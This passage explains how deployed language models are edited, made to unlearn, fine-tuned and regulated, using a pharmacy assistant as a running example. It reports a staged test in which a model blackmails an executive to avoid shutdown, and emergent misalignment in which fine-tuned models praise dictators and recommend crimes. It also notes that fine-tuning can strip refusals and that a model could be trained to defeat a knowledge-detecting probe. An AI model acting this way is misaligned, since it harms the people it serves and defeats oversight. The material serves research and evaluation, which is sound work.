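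These figures are more useful for describing how changes fail than for ranking the two methods, because the researchers also used ReLearn to rewrite facts. Some scores were also very low. With ten examples, editing Llama 3 8B gave 25% accuracy on the changed subject, the same as guessing on four-option questions.

Iofinova and Alistarh had more control because they invented their data. In one experiment, two properties of every subject always matched, so anyone who knew the first could infer the second. ROME changed the first property every time but the second only 90% of the time. When full fine-tuning made the model "forget" the first property for all subjects, the second remained almost intact. The model no longer gave the first property when asked, but it could still be inferred from the second.

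A second experiment used chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and therefore "Mary lives in Springfield". Editing Mary's employer almost never changed the model's answer about where she lived. But the model had probably never inferred the third statement from the first two, since it had seen all three in training. It could learn only about 80,000 subjects instead of 120,000, which suggests that it stored the third statement separately. The model is also tiny and can't reason its way to the answer as a modern chatbot can.

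### Removed or only suppressed

A model can stop giving an answer that it still contains. Suppose one number in the activations carries a patient's diagnosis, and the last part of the network learns to multiply this number by zero. The model's answers would no longer mention the diagnosis, but the earlier layers would compute it exactly as before. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue that the last part of the network can make the information in the answers very small, whatever the hidden activations contain. The information in those activations depends on the earlier layers, so suppressing the answers is not enough to erase it.

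Several other studies suggest that unlearning often works this way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mainly suppressed the usual wording of an answer and left the key facts largely intact. According to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), knowledge erased in one language often remains available in others. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that unlearning may be closer to suppression than to removal.

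*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that even a model that has completely lost a fact may be able to infer it from others. Someone who knows a patient's medicines can often guess the illness. The paper proposes mapping the supporting facts and removing the smallest set that would prevent the inference. This is more thorough than removing the fact alone, but each additional fact removed may be useful for other questions.

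Suppression can still be useful. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades removal by whom it has to withstand, from ordinary users to someone with full access to the weights. If a company wants its assistant to stop recommending a discontinued product, the removal only has to withstand ordinary users, so suppression is enough. Suppression may also be enough for dangerous knowledge in a closed model, provided that the supplier controls who can train the model and watches for attempts to get around the safeguard. It is much less useful once anyone can download the weights. It also doesn't satisfy a patient's request to delete their record, because the request covers what the company keeps as well as what the assistant tells people.

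### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

A model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can give the same wrong reply, so we can't tell them apart by the reply alone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows an idea from police work, where an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

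For a model, the details are the options in a multiple-choice question. The software records the activations at the end of each option. On questions the model is known to answer correctly, it then computes an average direction:

w = average of (activations at the right option − mean activations at the wrong options)

For a new question, the software multiplies each option's activations by w, position by position, and adds up the products. The option with the highest total is the one the model "recognises".

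In eight models that had been told to answer falsely, this method found the right option 70 to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer anyway, it did so only 28 to 40% of the time, where chance is 25%. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the rate fell to about what it was for questions the model had never known.

This result can be reconciled with the evidence for suppression. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt or password brings it back, and accepts that a little further training may still recover some of it. The test therefore shows that the model isn't using the knowledge, not that the weights have lost every trace of it. That supports the case that some removals are good enough for a model whose weights nobody else can change. RMU's low recognition score is unsurprising, because RMU scrambles the activations that the test reads. Someone could also train a model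 to defeat the test.

The most telling test would be to give the same further training to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the data. If the knowledge is absent, the unlearned model should learn the missing facts no faster than the other. If only the unlearned model recovers facts that the new training text doesn't contain or imply, it must have retained them. Researchers can train the comparison model for a benchmark of fictional authors, but hardly anyone can afford to do so when the unlearned data was part of a large model's pre-training.

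### The dose and the record

The pharmacy's test of the edited dose should include questions that depend on the maximum without asking for it, such as checking a prescription, counting the tablets for a long weekend, or planning a week of pain relief. Some questions should contain the old dose as a false assumption. If the assistant reasons before it answers, someone should also read the reasoning, because the assistant may start from the old maximum of 4 grams and reach a correct answer by luck.

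The assistant shouldn't abandon the new dose just because a pharmacist insists on the old one. But the next guideline may change the dose again, and then the assistant should follow the new page at once. The models trained on generated documents often argued back, citing details from the documents. An assistant that did this with an outdated dose would be dangerous, so a deep belief isn't always an advantage. The engineer should test how the assistant responds both to a user who simply objects and to a newer, dated entry from the document store.

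So retrieval, with a modest edit as backup, is still the better choice for updating a single dose. Generated documents would make more sense for a lasting change that affects many answers, such as a new national scale for kidney function.

The engineer can check for traces of the patient's record without a lie detector, because the original open model, from which the new assistant was retrained, is available for comparison. Researchers usually lack such a model. The engineer should ask both models the same questions about the patient, with the document store switched off. If the new assistant does clearly better, some trace of the record is probably still in the notes.

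## What else does a change disturb?

The engineer now has tests for the new dose, the deleted record and the missing question about kidneys. Each test covers only the change that prompted it, so none would show that training on incident reports had made the assistant hostile to customers or had erased the new dose.

The familiar side effect is forgetting, in which a model gets worse at its old tasks. Training can also change how a model behaves on subjects its training data didn't cover, and almost any change to the weights can weaken an earlier change.

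### A narrow lesson with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, praising dictators and recommending crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports of this experiment that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley's team, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the problem was, because those questions weren't handpicked.

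When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. The two sets of examples differed in what they implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes emergent misalignment to a few directions in the model's activations that correspond to a malicious character and exist before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data from four unrelated subjects used these same directions. It did so from the first training step, which used them more strongly when the examples implied worse intentions.

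The researchers tested this by removing the directions from the activations. If an activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), removing it leaves (0, 4). Doing this throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight gradient instead left the rate almost unchanged at 26.6%, presumably because training can reach the same activations by changing the weights in other ways.

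In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Transplanting it into a model that shared only the pre-training produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, a real but much weaker effect. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found that the training method affects whether fine-tuning uses the direction. An engineer therefore can't assume that an adapter has the same side effects as full fine-tuning on the same examples.

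Changing the training schedule doesn't seem to be an easy way to avoid misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules and found no strong example of a run that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. They also found that the damage varies between questions, and that the original model's activations on a question help to predict how badly the fine-tuned model will answer it.

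Fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) showed this by using one procedure for eight open-weight models and 13 training datasets, and scoring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. For the pharmacy, an assistant that gives reckless medical advice in 3% of its answers would be far worse than one that is boastful in 3%.

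Rare misbehaviour also takes many questions to find. If 0.5% of answers are bad, the engineer would need to ask about 600 open-ended questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The security-course result matters for the pharmacy's data because incident reports are full of wrong doses. The reports present these as mistakes, much like the course material, so training on them is probably safe. Some old consultation notes contain careless advice that nobody corrected. These are more like the insecure code, so the engineer should remove them before training on the notes again.

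### What generated documents do to the rest of a model

Sutradhar and Roger checked whether implanting a false fact through synthetic document fine-tuning makes a model readier to accept other things that don't exist. They used a test that Peter Nutter and colleagues introduced in 2026. The test asks whether something is real or fictional, supplies the start of the answer, "It is", and compares the probabilities of two next words:

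p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

The table shows Qwen3-8B's average p for 24 invented things (such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River), 24 real things of the same kinds, and 24 famous fictional things (such as Hogwarts).

| Model | Real | Famous fiction | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.063 | 0.343 |
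| Trained to accept any fact in a tag | 0.958 | 0.009 | 0.116 |

Implanting one fact in a model raised the average probability it assigned to an invented thing being real from under 1% to 34%. Its probabilities for real things were unaffected, and its scores on three general tests of knowledge, science and maths changed no more than would be expected from noise, so the usual tests would not have revealed the damage.

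The model trained to accept tagged facts did better, even though its training covered about 1,000 facts. The tags may have limited the damage, and so may the ordinary instructions in its training data, which were paired with the original model's answers.

The test measures only a single word of the model's output, with reasoning switched off, so it may exaggerate the effect on full answers. But pharmacists do mistype drug names, and an assistant that accepts a nonexistent drug as real might give a dose for it.

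Side effects can also be welcome. In one staged scenario, a model acting as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The original Qwen3.6-27B used the affair to blackmail the executive in 121 of 240 runs. After document training and reinforcement learning to accept tagged facts, it did so in 33 of 240. The training had nothing to do with blackmail, and Sutradhar and Roger don't explain the drop.

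Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that some of their trained models answered normally but then failed to stop, trailing off into random tokens or text like a web page. This happened in 2 to 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. They suspected that the training documents, which lack the format of a chat, were making the model unlearn the token that ends an answer. Adding that token to the documents wasn't enough to fix the problem.

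Højmark and Scheurer's models also did worse than before on tests of instruction-following and general knowledge, unlike those of Sutradhar and Roger. This may be partly because Højmark and Scheurer left out two things meant to limit side effects: the marker that Slocum and colleagues put before each document and, in some experiments, the ordinary web pages. They left these out to make models bring up the implanted fact more often.

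A change doesn't damage everything. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in Llama-3 8B, beliefs about control statements stayed largely stable. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that training models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their politics, but less so on questions further from the training material. The training still affected results on a test of gender bias. A sensible test therefore concentrates on closely related subjects and includes a few distant ones.

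The engineer can also look for side effects in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on 40,000 generated documents about a single false claim, such as a wrong tip for baking cakes. Comparing the models' activations before and after this training often revealed its subject, even when the models were processing random web text. A strong trace would be a reason to test more widely.

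### Combining edits, unlearning and compression

Owners often compress a model so it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning sets some weights to zero. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied how compression, editing and unlearning affect one another. They tested 417 combinations, mainly on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair of changes in both orders.

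Write s(A, B) for the model's score on some test, such as edit success, after change A and then change B. For a single choice of settings, their two measures are:

order-free error = 1 − the larger of s(A, B) and s(B, A)

order sensitivity = |s(A, B) − s(B, A)|

If compressing a model and then editing it gives 90% edit success, and the reverse order gives 60%, the order-free error is 0.1 and the order sensitivity is 0.3. The order-free error is the error rate of the better order, and the order sensitivity is the drop in edit success from using the worse one.

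The paper's formula for order-free error uses the smaller of the two orders' scores, but its text describes using the larger, and only the larger fits the results. For example, combining LoRA editing with gradient-ascent unlearning gives an order-free error of zero and an order sensitivity of 1 on edit success, so one order must have worked perfectly and the other failed completely.

The next table shows some of their results converted back into percentages. The edits came in batches of 50 facts, quantisation used 4 bits, and pruning removed 25% of the weights. MMLU is the test of general knowledge.

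| Editor and compression method | Edit success, better order | Edit success, worse order | MMLU, better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, AWQ quantisation | 100 | 92 | 59 |
| LoRA, GPTQ quantisation | 58 | 21 | 58 |
| MEMIT, Wanda pruning | 95 | 71 | 59 |
| MEMIT, SparseGPT pruning | 91 | 87 | 60 |

MMLU scores hardly vary, while edit success ranges from 21% to 100%, so a general test score is almost useless for checking whether the edits have survived.

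The best order for compressing and editing a model depends on the compression method. Compressing first was generally better with pruning and AWQ, but editing first was better with GPTQ. With most of these methods, an engineer who compresses first must still decompress the model to edit it, then compress it again.

Quantisation probably weakens edits partly because rounding can erase small changes to a weight, as it can when an engineer merges an adapter. An edit that spreads small changes over many weights could therefore lose much of its effect.

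Unlearning usually worked better before compression than after it. For one pair of methods, gradient difference unlearning and SparseGPT pruning, the order changed the score on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, by 22 percentage points.

Whether unlearning and editing could be combined depended mostly on the unlearning method. With RMU, edit success was at least 97% in the better order, and reversing the order changed it by at most one point. With gradient difference, edit success was nearly as high in the better order, but reversing the order lowered it by 40 to 67 points. RMU may have disturbed the edits less because it makes a much narrower change than gradient difference, which trained the last 16 of the model's 32 layers.

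The edits were unrelated to weapons, so combining changes that involve related facts could produce worse results. Results were broadly similar for two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, but differed more between models when editing was combined with compression. Kolbeinsson and colleagues leave open whether the patterns hold for much larger models.

### Edits under later fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them for unrelated tasks. Their 254 configurations covered three editing methods, up to 10,000 edits, and three ways of fine-tuning (full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA). The fine-tuning data were either common-sense questions or HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts.

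Edits usually faded. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA training on the common-sense questions cut edit success from 93.23% to 50.45%. The effect of full fine-tuning varied enormously between models, as these success rates after 1,000 edits show:

| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 10.2 |
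| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 81.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 98.7 |

Nobody has a good explanation for the differences between models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger feed-forward matrices may protect its edits, but matrix size doesn't explain why LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning on GPT-J, lowering AlphaEdit's success to 84.7%.

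They also suggest why AlphaEdit's edits are often more fragile. AlphaEdit writes its changes into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Later training can overwrite those directions freely because doing so rarely affects the loss on the new task. This explanation is plausible for Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL, but by the same reasoning AlphaEdit's edits to GPT-J should be fragile too.

Measurements of the activations support a more general explanation. Fine-tuning moved the activations much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Edits that later disappeared had moved them less than edits that survived.

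Freezing the edited layers doesn't protect the edits. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers of Llama 2, success on 1,000 CounterFact edits still fell to about 60%. They conclude that training all the layers does less harm, citing 90.55% success. This comparison looks doubtful, because in their main results 90.55% is the figure for GPT-2 XL, and Llama 2 reaches only 48.6 to 56.9%.

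When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer doesn't always return. In one case, the original model named Paris as the city where Laurent Cars worked, and the edit changed this to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model answered London. The pharmacy's assistant could also end up with a maximum dose that is neither the old nor the new one, and the engineer could miss this error by searching only for the old number.

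Fine-tuning can also repair an edit. In one of these models, an edit to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English failed at first, and the model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". The researchers think that edits in the same batch had interfered with one another and that fine-tuning removed some of the interference. The average success rate can therefore hide losses, because it stays the same if fine-tuning breaks 20 edits and repairs 20 others.

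Although fine-tuning can erase useful edits, it isn't a reliable way to remove harmful ones. Someone who downloads a model containing planted false facts might train an adapter and find half of those facts still there.

### Safety training under later fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken alignment, which is itself an earlier change to the model. This can happen even when the new data contains nothing harmful, because a model can forget when to refuse just as it forgets other old tasks. For example, after the pharmacy's assistant learns to write reports, it might start helping people forge prescriptions, which it used to refuse to do. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can do much more damage.

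Several defences reduce the loss of safe behaviour. The engineer can mix examples of safe behaviour into the new data (a form of replay), filter out harmful examples, limit how far training may move the weights, or add a short round of alignment training afterwards. With ordinary data, these measures can preserve much of the safe behaviour, but none guarantees it. They also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the training, because a person who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards can leave the defences out.

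### An order for the pharmacy

The changes to the document store and the system prompt should come first, because the new dose is urgent and neither change alters the weights. After that, changes that affect more weights should come before those that affect fewer.

| Step | Change | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the new guideline to the store and the kidney instruction to the system prompt | Whether the right entry reaches the model and the answer follows it |
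| 2 | Train the original open model on the cleaned notes | Questions about the patient, all doses, refusals, and open questions outside pharmacy |
| 3 | Train an adapter on the pharmacists' preferences, if the instruction isn't enough | All of step 2, and both missing and needless questions about kidneys |
| 4 | Fine-tune one matrix on the list of facts, if the old dose persists without the store | The new dose and its consequences, the other painkillers, refusals, and the kidney question |
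| 5 | Train the separate report adapter | The layout of reports and every number in them |
| 6 | Correct the confidence | Confidence on doses and on other questions, separately |

Removing the patient's record means starting again from the original weights, which would discard any earlier edit. Preference training comes before the edit because later training might erase the new dose. The engineer should keep the preference adapter loaded during step 4 so that the edit works in the model pharmacists will use. The confidence correction comes last because every earlier step can change how often the assistant is right, and alignment can also make it overconfident.

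The report adapter can disturb the edited maximum dose only while it is loaded, so the engineer should check that dose in reports generated with the adapter loaded.

The engineer should avoid compressing the model here, because at 16 GB it already runs on the company's machines. If the pharmacy later needs a smaller model, the engineer should choose the compression method before making the edit, because AWQ and GPTQ work better with editing and compression in opposite orders. The engineer should then run the tests on the compressed model.

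When a later request arrives, the engineer returns to the step it affects and repeats the tests from there on. For another deletion request, they return to step 2 and retrain the adapters. For a new guideline, they update the store and, if the edit is still needed, rerun step 4 from the weights saved before that step. The existing report adapter may still work on the new weights, but if it fails its test, retraining it takes only a few minutes.

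The engineer should keep a fixed set of perhaps 600 questions for these repeated tests. The assistant can answer them in a few minutes, but pharmacists would need 20 hours to read all the answers at two minutes each. After each step, a second model can compare every new answer with the previous one and flag those whose meaning has changed. Pharmacists can then read the flagged answers, all the answers about doses, and a random sample of the rest in case the second model missed a change.

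## Can computing cost measure how much a model has changed?

There are too many modified models on the market for a regulator to retest each one after every change, as the pharmacy can with its single assistant. The regulator therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new review.

The European Union's rule for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, relies on computation. The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for such a model on its "provider", usually the company that developed it. The provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who changes another company's model may become the provider of the changed version, but the Act doesn't specify when. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) proposes this test:

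computation used for the change > ⅓ × computation used to train the original model

### The case for counting operations

A company can estimate how much computation a change will take before making it, but it can test the changed model's behaviour only afterwards. It knows the size of the model and roughly how much text it will use, and it has to reserve processors in advance. The AI Act relies on such estimates for the largest models, whose providers must notify the Commission once they know that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. Under the guidelines, they should estimate the total before pre-training starts.

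The number of operations is also easy to compare with a limit. The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or certain kinds of media. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, defended that criterion as fairly straightforward for companies to apply.

The limit for changes is a ratio because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Training on 10 billion tokens takes ten times as many operations with 80 billion parameters as with 8 billion, so a fixed limit would be stricter for large models. With full training, the number of parameters cancels:

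6 × N × new tokens / (6 × N × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

The test is then whether the new text is more than a third as long as the original training text. That much text provides enough material for a new copyright policy and data summary to cover. The Commission also expects a model changed this much to differ significantly in its generality, capabilities or risks, though the guidelines contain no experiments showing why the threshold should be a third rather than a tenth.

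Training an adapter takes about 4N operations per token, so the new text would have to be half as long as the original training text to reach the threshold. By this ratio, a more efficient method counts as a smaller change even if the resulting model behaves the same.

### Half a million times below the line

Suppose the pharmacy's 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its original training would have taken 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares that threshold with the operations needed for some changes to such a model.

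| Change | Operations | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline or system prompt | No training | Not applicable |
| Computed edit to one fact | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 billion times |
| Full fine-tuning on 10 million tokens of notes | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Continued pre-training on 20 billion tokens | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 250 times |

To reach the threshold, the pharmacy would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. This would take one processor 19 years and cost about $330,000 at $2 per processor-hour. If the original model had been trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3 was, the notes would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 1.2 million.

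If the pharmacy couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, under the guidelines it would use 10²³ operations instead, or 10²⁵ for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. A third of 10²³ is still about 70,000 times the number of operations in the pharmacy's run.

Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 took 85% of the total computation, nearly six times as much as everything before it. This is well over the European Commission's threshold if Composer counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission acknowledges that few changes may meet the threshold at present, but it expects more to do so as companies spend more on modifying models.

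The test applies only to changes made by someone who is neither the original provider nor acting on its behalf. A provider's own later training is part of the same model's "lifecycle", however much computation it takes, and the provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout. The threshold therefore determines who is responsible for a changed model, which isn't quite the same as measuring how much it changed.

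### What the guideline requires

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines containing the one-third figure aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

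The guidelines call the figure an "indicative criterion" for a significant change, and the FAQ says that each case still needs its own assessment. A company just below the figure therefore has a strong argument that it isn't a provider, but it can't be certain. The pharmacy may not be exempt even if it only uses the assistant internally, because under the guidelines a model can count as placed on the market when internal processes essential to serving customers depend on it.

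When a company crosses the threshold with an ordinary general-purpose model, it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, as the new provider. For a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks. A company that crossed the threshold with an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have more paperwork to do but would not need a safety review.

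The AI Act has another rule for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used in recruitment. A change to such a system is a "substantial modification" if the original conformity assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. This definition doesn't depend on how much computation the change took. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. The high-risk rules now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

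### Cheap changes with large effects

Hacker and Holweg object in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a small amount of training can greatly change a model's behaviour. Their main technical example is emergent misalignment, which GPT-4o developed after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They also imagine an organisation fine-tuning a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If this didn't make the organisation a provider, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot under the Act's systemic-risk rules, because the original developer hadn't done the fine-tuning.

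The amount of computing used is a meaningless measure of some changes. For example, a system prompt can instruct a model to deceive its users without any training. Afdideh and colleagues say a computing threshold may also miss model editing and activation steering. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, expects such thresholds to become poorer guides to risk as fine-tuning, small specialised models and distillation (training one model to imitate another) improve.

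A defender of the threshold can reply that it was meant to spare companies work, not to measure behaviour. If a company had to test every fine-tuned model to find out whether it was a provider, it would already have done much of that work. A clear line spares thousands of small businesses this expense. Below the line, the original developer is often better placed to look for danger, since a little training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. TinyLoRA, which trained only 13 numbers, is an example. The developer can fine-tune its own model before release to see which abilities appear. The Commission reasons similarly about systemic-risk models, saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how changes above the line will affect the risk.

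This is a good argument for using computation to divide up responsibility, but it leaves two gaps. Developers don't foresee every change that takes little computation, and few people would have guessed that training on insecure code could make a model praise dictators. The original developer has systemic-risk duties only if its model is classified as having systemic risk, and 7.2 × 10²³ operations is about one-fourteenth of the level at which the Act presumes that risk.

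In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the following months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments. The one-third rule doesn't go out of date in quite this way, because its limit grows with the computing used to train the original model.

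### Adding a check for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a second way for a company to become a provider. Under their "compute and consequence scanning" test, the company would also look for ways the changed model could fail. They borrow this step from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. If the company found a major new risk, it would become a provider even if the change took almost no computation.

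They apply the test to several cases:

- Fine-tuning on carefully selected industrial data would usually not count as substantial.
- Fine-tuning on news reports that lead the model to accuse a real person of a crime would count, because the data made this risk foreseeable.
- Retrieval from an ordinary company archive wouldn't count, but retrieval from a nuclear regulator's files might.

Their news-report example suggests that the pharmacy's training on consultation notes could count as well, since the notes contained patients' names and illnesses. The threshold and the scan would then lead to opposite conclusions about the same 20-minute run. Removing the names first would make the scan's result more favourable but hardly change the number of operations.

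Hacker and Holweg also discuss a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by retrieving an outdated manual. They wouldn't usually classify the assistant's owner as a model provider. The tests required of systemic-risk providers might compare the answer with the stored manual and so miss that the manual is outdated. Liability for any injury gives the owner a better reason to keep the manual current.

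Adding the scan is an improvement because it catches foreseeable dangers that the threshold misses. But the scan is much easier to get wrong than the threshold, because the company doing it has a financial reason to find nothing, and a scan done before training can easily miss surprises such as emergent misalignment. Some testing after the change is therefore still necessary.

### Measuring the weights instead

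An auditor who has both sets of weights could ignore the training run and measure how far the weights moved:

size of change = √(sum of (new weight − old weight)²)

Measuring the distance between a model's parameters before and after training requires no trust in the company's training records. But the same distance can have very different effects. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered the differences between models' parameters before and after post-training. They could substantially change individual values, the shape of their distribution, their relative sizes and even their signs while the models kept their performance. This held for language models trained to follow instructions, reasoning models and vision models.

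To explain the result, they approximate the loss near the trained weights. If e is the list of alterations, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, then:

change in loss ≈ gᵀe + ½eᵀHe

Suppose the gradient is zero and the Hessian H is diagonal, with entries of 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another. Changing either weight by 0.1 moves the model the same distance, but the loss rises by 0.5 for the first weight and only 0.00005 for the second. The second weight would have to change by 10 to raise the loss by 0.5.

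An engineer can change almost every weight in the two matrices of a feed-forward layer without changing the model's answers, apart from rounding. Rearranging the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second in the same way only shuffles the order of the numbers that pass between them. A narrow edit, by contrast, can change the maximum dose the model states for a drug.

Tang and colleagues' result rules out distance alone as a reliable measure of how much a model has changed. It doesn't show that every alteration is safe. They were partly trying to explain where performance breaks down, and a model can keep its benchmark scores while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Comparing the models' answers directly, for example by KL divergence, is a better measure, though the result depends on which questions the auditor asks.

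Comparing weights is more useful for checking whether they have changed at all. A difference of zero would support a company's claim that it only added an adapter or a document.

### Approving a description in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and bases its review on a description of the change. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, an article by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when a software change could significantly alter safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval for expected changes in advance.

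The Federal Register notice (2024) recommends that a plan contain the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission each time. The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

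In a plan for a dosing assistant regulated as a device, the manufacturer might commit to replacing a dosing entry whenever the national guideline changes. It could also commit to running 300 test questions, having pharmacists review every answer, and returning to the previous version after any wrong dose. It would also list risks, such as the assistant mixing the old and new doses. Retraining the model to diagnose illnesses would fall outside this plan, even if it took less computation than the previous update.

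A plan works best for changes the manufacturer can foresee, and regulators have to be able to judge what it contains. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of FDA submissions that found technical details missing, including details needed to judge a model's reliability. Despite these gaps, an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

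### A log that separates the layers

A plan or log needs precise terms for what changed. If the log lists the adapter and the document store separately, as the rewritten hospital entry of Afdideh and colleagues does, someone who later finds an outdated recommendation knows to check the store first.

A radiology assistant might combine these two layers with a prompt that enforces the hospital's report template:

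| Layer | What it changes | How long it lasts | What to retest after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on the hospital's reports | Adds parameters | Until someone replaces the file | Findings, measurements and wording |
| Store of clinical guidelines | Adds text to the input | Until someone updates the store | Whether the right passage arrives and the report follows it |
| Prompt with the report template | Adds text to every input | Until someone issues a new version | Whether every section is present and correctly filled in |

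The hospital can update, test and withdraw each of the three layers separately, but it should also test them together. A count of training operations would cover only the adapter, so it would not include a new guideline that altered the advice in every report.

The full profile adds the reason for each change and the data behind it. Afdideh and colleagues present their six dimensions as a vocabulary for such records. They do not offer a rule for when a change needs approval, which still depends on the system's purpose, its risks and the law that applies. The dimensions also leave out output filters, watermarks and human review, though these can matter to a regulator. A hospital that stopped having radiologists check the reports would need to record this elsewhere in its log.

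### Checking that the log is true

A profile records what someone says they changed. If the hospital's log lists the original weights as frozen, the auditor can check this by comparing the weight file's digital fingerprint with one from the original developer. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file almost always produces a different code. The auditor must also check that the running system uses that file.

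Claims about training data are harder to check, because different data can produce the same weights. The auditor could repeat the training from the logged data, code and starting weights. If the resulting weights closely matched the model's, that would support the log, but they may not match exactly because processors can round numbers slightly differently.

A log can also be accurate even if the change it describes failed. The adapter may have been trained on exactly the reports listed and still output a made-up measurement. Only tests of the finished system can reveal this, so each log entry should include the test questions, the results and the version tested.

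### Personal data in the weights

The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so being 500,000 times below their computation threshold doesn't change the pharmacy's duties over the patient's record under the GDPR, which applies however little computation is used. Under Article 17, a person can require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, for example if the company no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. Exceptions include records that the law requires a company to keep. A pharmacy may have to keep its record of a prescription but have no similar reason to keep the patient's details in its training data.

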